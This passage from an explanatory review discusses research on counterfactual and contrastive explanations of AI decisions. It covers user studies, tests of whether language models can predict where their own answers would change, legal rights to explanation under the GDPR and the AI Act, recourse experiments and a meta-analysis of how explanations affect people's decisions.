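The overall figure combines subjects with very different results. Several measures of change had moderate to strong correlations with ratings of the mushroom examples. The correlations for obesity mostly had the opposite sign, and those for heart disease were weak. The paper concludes that people preferred smaller changes in the mushroom examples and more detailed examples about obesity. However, participants rated answers from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers reversed this scale before calculating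 the correlations. If they didn't, both preferences would be the opposite of those reported.

With 25 to 30 examples per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Combining several computed measures did not help, as even the best type of prediction model usually did worse than giving every example the average rating.

People's own judgments predict their satisfaction much better. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 examples by 196 people, after excluding ten others. The strongest predictors were feasibility (how realistic it would be to make the change) and trust (the belief that the change would produce the promised outcome). Each extra point on either rating was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction on a six-point scale,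 with the other ratings held constant.

In one example, a woman who worked 20 hours a week was told that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. A feasibility rating can reflect the years of work the degree would take, unlike a count of changed features.

The link between feasibility and satisfaction doesn't prove that making an example more feasible would make people more satisfied. The same people gave all the ratings, so someone who liked an example overall may have rated it highly on everything. But the result fits well with the limits that people described to Choudhury and colleagues.

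Domnich and colleagues also found that complexity was largely unrelated to satisfaction, and conclude that more detail need not make people less satisfied. This conclusion is doubtful because participants rated complexity on a scale from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with the ideal at 0. If people dislike both extremes, a linear analysis can find almost no relationship even when complexity matters a great deal. Satisfied people mostly gave ratings near 0, while dissatisfied people chose the extremes more often.

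### Learning per minute and remembering later

None of these studies directly measured how quickly understanding grew. Kölmel and colleagues came closest by giving everyone the same amount of time, but they tested people only at the end. Their results would look the same whether a group reached its final score after ten minutes or after 25. Cheng and colleagues recorded how long people took, but let them decide when to stop.

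A better experiment would randomly assign people to spend, say, 5, 15 or 30 minutes with each version and then test them without it. The results would show how much people gain from extra time, and whether they gain less from interactive tools at first because they have to learn the controls. The experiment would also ask people how mentally demanding the work was, since time alone doesn't fully measure effort. In Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, people who set the sliders spent the least time on each case but found the work the most demanding.

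These studies did not test what people remembered after a delay either. Kölmel and colleagues cite the educational theory that people learn by testing ideas for themselves. If exploring a model mainly helps people remember how it works, a test right after the session could miss the benefit.

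## Can a language model show where its own decisions would change?

In published tests, language models have not reliably shown where their own decisions would change. When asked for a changed input that would reverse their answer, models from 2024 and 2025 mostly wrote one that worked but changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they mostly changed too little to reverse the answer. Results improve when a program runs each edit and returns the result, but the model is then searching for the change by testing edits.

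### Asking instead of searching

An outside program has to search for a counterfactual example, but anyone can ask a language model to edit the input so that the model's answer would change. This takes seconds and requires no technical skill. However, the edit is only a prediction, and the model may still give its original answer when run on the edited input.

Checking the claim requires giving the model the edited input in a fresh conversation, because in the old one the first answer and the request to reverse it are still part of the input and could influence the result. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy introduced self-generated counterfactuals in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) and found that the reliability of these counterfactuals depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

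In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), a model labels the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. When asked for a minimal edit that would make the label positive, it writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." In a new conversation, the model labels this version positive, so the changed example is valid. But the edit replaces all three criticisms, so it doesn't show whether replacing one would have been enough.

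A single check may not be enough either, because a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). It is safer to run the original and the changed input many times each and compare how often each answer appears.

### Too far or not far enough

To measure how much an example overshoots, researchers need to know the nearest input that would have changed the model's answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used three tasks small enough to list every possible input. The models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient had heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task had between 1,600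 and 1,936 possible inputs. The researchers collected each model's answer to all of them, so they could look up whether an example was valid and find the nearest valid one.

They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. For every input, they asked the model for a revision that would change its answer and, separately, for the smallest such revision. They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results. The excess distance is how much further the model's example was from the input than the nearest valid one, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes. This table gives averages over the seven models.

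| Task | Valid, any revision | Valid, smallest revision | Excess distance, any revision | Excess distance, smallest revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House price | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The excess distances cover only the valid examples, which makes the last column look better than it is, because a small edit changes the decision mainly when the original input is already close to the boundary. The models found a nearest valid example only 3% of the time when asked for any revision, and 15% when asked for the smallest.

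An example that changes more than it needs to is true but often obvious. When o3 had to change a house so that its value rose above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. If the edit is too small to change the decision, the explanation is false, and a person who believes it will think the decision boundary is closer than it is.

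One case shows how a model arrives at a large edit. DeepSeek-R1 70B, which writes out its reasoning, had answered that an 8,000-square-foot house with one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors cost more than $1.5 million. The researchers asked it to revise the house so that its answer would change to "below". In its reasoning, the model first tried 500 square feet, rejected that as perhaps too extreme, and chose 2,000 as more reasonable. It kept the single bedroom and reduced the house to two bathrooms and two floors.

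The area fell by 6,000 out of a possible 9,500 square feet, or 0.63 of its range. The bathrooms fell by 0.67 of their range and the floors by 0.33, so the distance, averaged over four features, is 0.41. Removing 500 square feet, the smallest possible change to the area, would have given a distance of 0.013. Mayne and colleagues do not report whether this edit changed the answer, although 78% of the model's unconstrained house examples did. Even if it did, a reader would learn only that the boundary lies somewhere between two very different houses, not whether a smaller area alone would have been enough.

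The reasoning in this case is about house prices in general, for example that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and not about what the model itself would answer. Mayne and colleagues read 30 such pieces of reasoning and found no explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer in any of them. They then gave the model a six-step procedure that included predicting its own answer to at least five candidates. The share of valid examples rose only from 21% to 23%, and the predictions were often wrong.

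The researchers also tested two other possible causes. Some models had trouble with the distance measure, but o3 picked the nearest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials and still failed at the main task. The boundary was also stable enough to find. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid examples stayed invalid under every wording.

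### Larger models and newer models

Among small models, size makes a big difference to how often a model's edits change its own answer. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, using film reviews and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When models got a plain request to edit film reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's own answer ranged from 3% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

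Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Both results could be true if small models often can't write an edit that works, while larger ones can but misjudge how much they need to change. Kalyvas and colleagues could not test for this misjudgment because they measured how much of the original text survived, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would also have worked.

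The researchers also tried asking the model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. The edits then fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, but they succeeded about as often. Averaged over all the models and both tasks, the success rate was 63% with this step and 62% with a plain request, although the paper describes the step as lowering the rate. Edits can therefore look more sensible to people without being a better guide to how the model decides.

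This paper dates from September 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024. No one appears to have repeated the boundary test on the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable, so the figures above don't measure what those models can do.

### Trying again after a failed edit

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a system in which a language model edits a text and the classifier being explained labels the result. If the label hasn't changed, the language model receives feedback and tries again, until an edit changes the label or the system reaches the maximum number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that most affected its output, or the language model's own written criticism of the edit.

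The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, which are older and much smaller than the language models that wrote the edits. iFlip therefore tests whether a language model can explain another model's decisions, not its own.

When iFlip used Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and written criticism as feedback, BERT gave 90% of the edited news articles a different topic label. Three earlier methods changed the label for between 42% and 64% of articles, but iFlip's edits changed the original meaning more than two of those methods' edits did.

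Much of the improvement seems to come from repeated attempts. With a smaller editor, OLMo2-7B, a direct request changed 31% of the news labels. Repeated attempts without feedback changed 74%, and adding written criticism did not raise that figure. Criticism did raise success from 51% to 64% on a harder task, where the editor had to rewrite one sentence to change its logical relation to another. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further revisions sometimes undid it.

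Three people rated examples based on ten news articles. On a six-point scale, their overall satisfaction averaged 5.1 for iFlip, compared with 2.7 and 2.9 for two of the earlier methods. They also rated iFlip higher on how fully the example explained the decision and how feasible the change was. But they didn't have to predict the label of a new article, so the ratings don't measure understanding.

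The same loop could check a language model's claims about itself. For the 8,000-square-foot house, a program could try 7,500 square feet in a fresh conversation, then 7,000, and stop when the answer changed. This would find the limit for area if there is one, but it would be less convenient than just asking the model.

### Predicting the answer to an altered question

Most explanations from language models are ordinary sentences rather than edited inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a reader could use these explanations to predict the model's answers to altered questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has correctly predicted the model's answer, even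 though not all birds can fly.

GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, and gave the reason that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. From that reason, a reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

On factual questions like these, people read the explanations and predicted the model's answers. Counting only questions where the explanation implied an answer, their predictions were correct about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. The study did not compare them with people who had not seen the explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations seemed had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well people could predict the model's answers from them. In a second task, where the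 model chose the better of two replies, GPT-4 replaced the human readers.

Open-ended answers are harder to test. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model's explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can then predict that the model's summary of an article on the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording.

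Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The readers were five other language models. Each saw a case and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to a real case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

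gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if explanations raised accuracy from 75% to 82%, the gain would be 28%, because they added 7 of the 25 percentage points missing from a perfect score. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most on predicting diabetes, with 43%.

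About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

Training can make a model's reasoning more predictive, but mostly in narrow cases. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let a reader, again a language model, predict their answers to altered questions. When the only alteration was a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, the reader's score for detecting the hint's influence rose by 35 points. On more varied alterations, the reader's accuracy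 rose by 2 points. A model can learn to mention one known kind of influence much more easily than to describe whatever affects its answer.

### People gained less than model readers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. This small difference may be due to chance, or to practice, since the explanations always came second. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

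Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the altered question, but not when the question changed a condition they never mentioned. Some persuasive details led people to abandon a correct guess. Because GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one person predicted that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

Two language models did the same task with explanations from three models, including GPT-4. The weaker reader gained about 31 points on average and the stronger one about 15. Part of this gap may exist only because the model readers could decline to answer, which probably lowered their scores before they saw the explanations. But on the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured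 in 2026 may not carry over to people.

### Does a model have special knowledge of itself?

If a model has information about itself that other models lack, its own explanations should be more useful than theirs. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the model's own explanation. This suggests some self-knowledge, but the other models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain.

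Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. This study used trained yes-or-no predictions, while the other used explanations that models wrote without special training. In both, an outside model with the right evidence did about as well as the model itself.

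Training made Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B considerably better at predicting the effects of edits, including on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same conversations. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak models that read them but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific edits and were often wrong about their effects.

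### Changing the prompt and watching the result

Anyone who uses a chatbot can test it by changing a few words of a prompt and sending both versions. Karvonen and colleagues automated this. In their system, CHIVE, one language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another, suggests possible causes, and runs 5 to 15 experiments that each edit the prompt. A separate model judges how well the results support the explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with one of Anthropic's Opus models and less than a tenth of that with Qwen3.5-397B.

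One investigation began with code that picks a random number using two inputs named "max" and "min". With the values 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs, usually 2 to 9. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 runs. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

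The researchers also had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself in this way to produce its training data. A model can therefore help find out what changes its own behaviour if it runs the experiments instead of guessing their results. The evaluation cases were relatively clean because the researchers filtered out edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that shifted with trivial rewording. The method finds an edit that changes the model's behaviour but doesn't establish that it is the smallest such edit.

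None of these studies tested whether people understand a language model better after editing prompts themselves. The closest evidence is the university admissions experiment described earlier, in which people who could change an applicant's details learned more than people who browsed fixed profiles. That algorithm always gave the same decision for the same applicant, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a person who tries each version once could mistake chance for an effect of the edit. For example, Gemma avoided the error in 4 of 30 runs even with the original names in the code, so someone who ran that prompt once might have seen no error.

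## Do changed examples improve the decisions people make?

Changed examples have not reliably improved people's decisions. In an experiment on advice for rejected applicants, a changed example led to about as many successful second applications as a plain list of reasons. When the suggested change didn't suit the applicant's circumstances, successful second applications took longer. When people make decisions with an AI's advice, explanations of any kind have added little to the benefit of the advice alone.

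A rejected applicant needs an explanation that shows how to get a better decision next time, but a doctor or judge advised by an AI needs one that helps them decide whether to follow the advice. Researchers call the help given to the applicant algorithmic recourse.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Wachter and colleagues made their 2017 proposal, it was unclear whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does.

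The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. When the customer asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight and sent a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought the company should disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each of the customer's details, and the intervals within which different data would receive the same value. These intervals are a little like the ranges in a region counterfactual. But the Court of Justice said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so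 that the customer can understand which of their data it used.

The judgment also says that the court in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This allows counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them, and the formal ruling at the end doesn't repeat the point. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives the idea more prominence, but also says only that such information "could" be appropriate.

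A single example might not be enough. The debt-20 example, for instance, leaves out the lender's use of income. Several examples or a range would come closer to what the judgment requires. If a lender objects that these would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

According to the judgment, the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The experiments below tested reapplication, so they don't show which explanations would help people contest a decision.

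The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. The official text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, so it can also apply when a human makes the final choice. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals or any other format for the explanation.

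An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the obligations for these systems to December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act.

### Reapplying for an internship

Researchers have proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals, many of them for recourse. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested whether counterfactuals are the right kind of explanation for recourse.

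In three experiments, each with about 100 people, participants played careers advisers to students whom a company had turned down for an internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from 0 to 5 stars. Participants chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters, and each course added one star to one skill. A model then accepted or rejected the improved CV.

Participants were told to get each student accepted as quickly as possible, because the students were struggling to pay their rent and might face eviction. A successful plan took at least two semesters. It earned a bonus of 5 cents if it took two and 1 cent if it took three.

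The explanation appeared as feedback from the hiring manager. In the first experiment, it was either a counterfactual example (the most similar CV that the company would have accepted) or a list of three skills in order of importance. Lenders already use similar lists to explain credit scores. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation, on different tasks.

The model and the explanations did not account for the timetable or the rent. In half the tasks, a student could complete the courses suggested by the counterfactual in two semesters. In the other half, those courses would take three semesters, although a different successful plan would take only two.

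An example with the model's actual weights shows why the two explanations might lead to different plans. Each star adds 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2 points, depending on which of the four skills it is in. Suppose a student is 2.4 points short. The nearest counterfactual example has three more stars in the skill with the highest weight, which add exactly 2.4 points (3 × 0.8). If the timetable has no courses in that skill in the first semester and only two in the second, the student would have to wait until the third semester to earn the last star.

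Two courses in the top skill and two in the next most important one would add 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6 points, and the student could finish them in two semesters. An adviser who has seen the ranked list might well try this, but one who has seen only the counterfactual example has no reason to think the second skill could make up for the first.

In the second experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the list with a bar chart that showed the relative importance of each skill. In the third, they compared the list with two counterfactual examples shown side by side. The table gives the share of students accepted and the average number of semesters for successful plans.

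| Experiment and explanation | Accepted | Semesters when the advice fitted the timetable | Semesters when it clashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1: List | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2: Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2: List | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3: Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3: List | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

The researchers had expected the single counterfactual to get more students accepted, because it states exactly what would be enough, but it didn't (p = 0.57). When the advice clashed with the timetable, the counterfactual also led to much slower plans. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so the counterfactual's average of 2.90 means that about 90% took three, compared with 47% for the list. Given the acceptance rates, roughly 8% of students got in within two semesters with the counterfactual and 41% with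 the list.

Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even though the timetable was on the screen and they knew about the risk of eviction. Participants who had used the list mentioned time more often when they described how they had chosen courses. The counterfactual seems to have drawn attention to whether they would be accepted and away from how soon.

The bar chart gave more information than the list but didn't lead to better plans. When the advice clashed with the timetable, the plans were slightly slower (p = 0.01), apparently because people saw how far ahead the top skill was and took more courses in it. One participant took two astronomy courses because astronomy was "almost double the importance of the others".

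Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by 16 points, the best result for counterfactuals in these experiments. The third experiment also included timetables that fitted only one of the two examples. Participants generally picked that one, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for the list. But when neither example fitted the timetable, showing two was no better than showing one. Some participants wrongly concluded from these accurate examples that the student would have to risk eviction whatever they chose, when a faster plan existed.

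### How far the internship results apply

The clashes were deliberate, so these experiments show that a counterfactual can mislead people in this way but not how often it would. In the first experiment, the counterfactual shortened plans by 0.08 semesters relative to the list when it fitted the timetable and lengthened them by 0.43 when it clashed. At those rates, the list leads to faster plans on average if the advice clashes with people's circumstances in more than about one case in six.

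Upadhyay and colleagues expect clashes to be common in practice, because no algorithm can account for everything that matters to an applicant. A lender's system might suggest that an applicant earn more, without any data showing that they look after children and can't take extra shifts. The applicant might find it easier to use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card, but the counterfactual doesn't include that option.

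On the other hand, the model suited the list unusually well. It added up four weighted ratings, so the order of importance was the same for every student, and a strong skill could always make up for a weak one. If a lender accepts anyone with a high enough income or a low enough debt, a ranked list, like importance scores, doesn't show that either one would be enough, whereas two counterfactual examples would.

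The participants were also advising imaginary students for a few cents. Real applicants know their own circumstances better and have more reason to look for a faster route. They may also have less patience for working out a plan from a list.

People liked the lists least in all three experiments. Only 26% preferred the list to the single counterfactual, 24% to the bar chart and 25% to the two counterfactuals. Those who favoured counterfactuals liked having exact numbers to aim for. Those who favoured lists said they had more choice, and some found the counterfactuals misleading. A company that chose explanations based on what customers liked would probably choose the kind that led to slower plans when circumstances got in the way.

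All the explanations in these experiments withheld the full decision rule, because institutions don't want applicants to game it. If applicants could test any plan on the model before committing to it, they could find one that suited them, much as people explored the university admissions algorithm by changing an applicant's details. A compromise, which Upadhyay and colleagues consider promising, would be a tool such as GAM Coach, which lets people say which changes they would find difficult and compare several counterfactuals. In GAM Coach's own user studies, people considered it useful and preferred personalised plans, but these opinions don't show whether the plans work better.

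### Clinicians and judges

A person who receives advice from an AI has to decide whether to trust it. Researchers call it overreliance when people follow AI advice that is wrong.

In 2023, Lee and Chew studied clinicians and laypeople who assessed a physical condition with an AI's help. Upadhyay and colleagues report that both groups followed the AI's wrong assessments less often when shown counterfactuals than when shown feature-based explanations. In the internship experiments, however, people relied too much on the counterfactuals themselves.

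The difference may come from what the person has to do with the example. In the clinic, a counterfactual describes how the patient would have to differ for the AI's assessment to change. A clinician can compare this with the actual patient, and may become suspicious if the assessment depends on something medically unimportant. In the internship task, the counterfactual was a ready-made plan that participants could follow without questioning anything.

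Judges responded much less favourably. In a qualitative study by Yacoby and colleagues, which Upadhyay and colleagues also describe, judges saw counterfactual explanations of a defendant's pretrial risk assessment. They misinterpreted the explanations at first, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise. The study doesn't show that the judges decided badly, but an explanation can't improve decisions if the people making them ignore it. Researchers won't see this problem in a laboratory experiment that requires participants to read every explanation.

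Results for professionals were inconsistent across these two studies and the earlier one with two radiologists. The clinicians became better at resisting wrong advice, the judges stopped using the explanations, and the radiologists grew no more suspicious of the network's false alarms. The tasks differed so much that each result might hold only for its own setting.

Some evidence from people without special expertise is encouraging. Celar and Byrne (2023) used the same task design as the drink-driving experiment but also analysed people's own decisions. Upadhyay and colleagues report that these decisions were more accurate with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. The drink-driving experiment found no significant advantage for counterfactuals over causal explanations when people predicted the app's decisions, so an explanation may help someone decide without noticeably improving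 their understanding of how the system works.

In the house price experiment by Röber and colleagues, region counterfactuals led people to rely on the AI more. This doesn't by itself show that they decided better, because following an AI more often improves decisions only if people do so when it is right and not when it is wrong.

### Explaining why the AI's answer differs from yours

Another approach keeps the input unchanged and compares two possible answers. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) explained why an AI chose one option instead of the one a person would probably have chosen.

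One of the imaginary clients, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, with the explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for muscles, but pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation keeps everything about Natalie the same, whereas a counterfactual explanation would change something about her, perhaps by stating that the AI would have suggested resistance training if she had wanted only to build muscle.

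In Miller's terms, pilates is the fact and resistance training is the foil. Researchers often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations, partly because the two are hard to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes. If a lender can only approve or refuse, explaining why it refused rather than approved is close to saying what would have led to approval. When there are seven possible exercises, the system has to select which of the other six to include in the explanation.

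Many methods pick the alternative that the model ranks closest. Buçinca and colleagues instead trained a second model on choices that laypeople had made without help, and used it to predict the most likely human choice that differs from the AI's. The system then scores both exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert's choices, and subtracts one set of scores from the other.

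Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilates scores 3 for flexibility and 1 for muscle building, while resistance training scores 0 and 2. The differences are +3 and −1. If both exercises score the same for being indoors, that difference is 0. The explanation emphasizes flexibility, may mention that pilates is worse for building muscle, and leaves out the indoor setting because it doesn't help in choosing between the two. The language model GPT-4 turns these differences into ordinary sentences.

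The experiment compared five groups totaling 628 people after exclusions. Everyone chose exercises for 5 clients without help, then for 14 clients with any support their group received, then for 5 more without help. One group had no AI, and another saw ordinary explanations that listed all the reasons for the AI's choice. Two groups saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with a predicted human choice in one group and with a random alternative in the other. In the last group, people chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's suggestion was better than theirs.

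| Group | Correct in the final test, without help | Correct while support was available |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% |
| Ordinary explanations | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 47% | 56% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 57% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | Not stated |

People's own skill improved most when the explanation addressed the choice they would probably have made. In the final test, they scored significantly higher than people who had seen ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was 8 percentage points, or 0.35 standard deviations, which is 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. Their advantage over people whose explanations addressed a random alternative was not quite significant (p = 0.09), so it is less certain that predicting people's choices made the difference. Even a random exercise usually suited the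 client in some way, so it may have been a reasonable alternative to discuss.

Using each person's actual choice as the contrast produced no significant gain over ordinary explanations. People also felt less competent and less in control when shown AI criticism of a choice they had already made.

The comparison with the group that had no AI is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people in the AI groups who got fewer than 20% of the answers right, but they don't describe the same rule for the group without AI. If they applied the rule only to the AI groups, those groups lost some of their weakest members and would look better. This doesn't affect the comparison between explanations in the same way, because all those groups had AI support.

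While people had AI support, contrastive explanations didn't improve their decisions compared with ordinary ones. They didn't reduce overreliance either. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw ordinary explanations or the predicted contrast. They answered 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 29% for people without AI.

The study's design made these errors hard to resist, because whenever the AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose by mistake. Some participants who appeared to be following the AI would have picked that exercise anyway. The explanation then compared that exercise with an even worse one, so neither option was correct. A comparison might help people notice errors if the alternative were sometimes better.

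People also rejected a lot of good advice. The AI was right for 10 of the 14 clients, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 71%, but people with AI support averaged only 56%. Since they were right 14% of the time when the AI was wrong, they must have been right about 73% of the time when it was right. They could have done better by trusting the AI more overall, which would have required no understanding, or by learning to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

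Participants improved at choosing exercises, not at predicting what the AI would suggest. None of the groups saw changed inputs, so the experiment can't show whether a contrastive explanation teaches more than a counterfactual one. The experiment does support the idea behind Bayesian teaching that an explanation should depend on what the learner already believes.

The gain appeared minutes after the training, and nobody tested whether it lasted. People who scored higher on a measure of open-mindedness benefited more from the contrast with a predicted choice, getting 52% of the final answers right compared with 42% for the others. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

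### What explanations add to AI advice

The broadest evidence on decisions comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 papers. All the studies measured how often people made the correct choice in a classification task. Haag compared people who received explanations with people who had no help and, separately, with people who saw the AI's predictions without explanations.

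In a comparison covering 4,589 participants, people who had both AI predictions and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But the improvement could come entirely from the predictions, since a person can do better just by copying an accurate AI.

Comparing people who had the AI's predictions and explanations with people who had only the predictions isolates the effect of the explanations. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved decisions by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). With an effect of this size, a typical person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people without them, where 50% would mean no benefit.

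Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding many participants. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk and only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

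The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49):

| Type of explanation | Effect compared with AI advice alone, in SD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar or typical examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The studies found no clear difference in performance between types of explanation. This is weaker than Haag's conclusion that the type doesn't systematically affect performance. The interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include a modest benefit, a modest harm, or the same effect as feature importance. The counterfactual category also includes anchor explanations, which Haag describes as changes that leave the prediction the same. These are closer to "even if" examples than to counterfactuals, so the result isn't only about examples that reverse a decision.

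Haag's meta-analysis also excludes several kinds of study covered here: experiments in which people predicted a model's output, experiments in which each person tried several kinds of support, as in the internship task, and studies that showed explanations only after a task to help people with the next one. The analysis is therefore good evidence about choices people make with an explanation on the screen, but it provides little evidence about whether explanations teach people anything they can use later.

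Average accuracy can also stay the same when an explanation improves some decisions and worsens others. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an explanation leads people to correct five more of its 20 errors but also to reject five more of its 80 right answers. Their accuracy wouldn't change, even though ten of their decisions would. Those changes could matter a great deal for a doctor if missing an illness does more harm than ordering an unnecessary test. Researchers can detect both effects by reporting results separately for right and wrong AI advice.

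## How can a correct example leave a person with a wrong belief?

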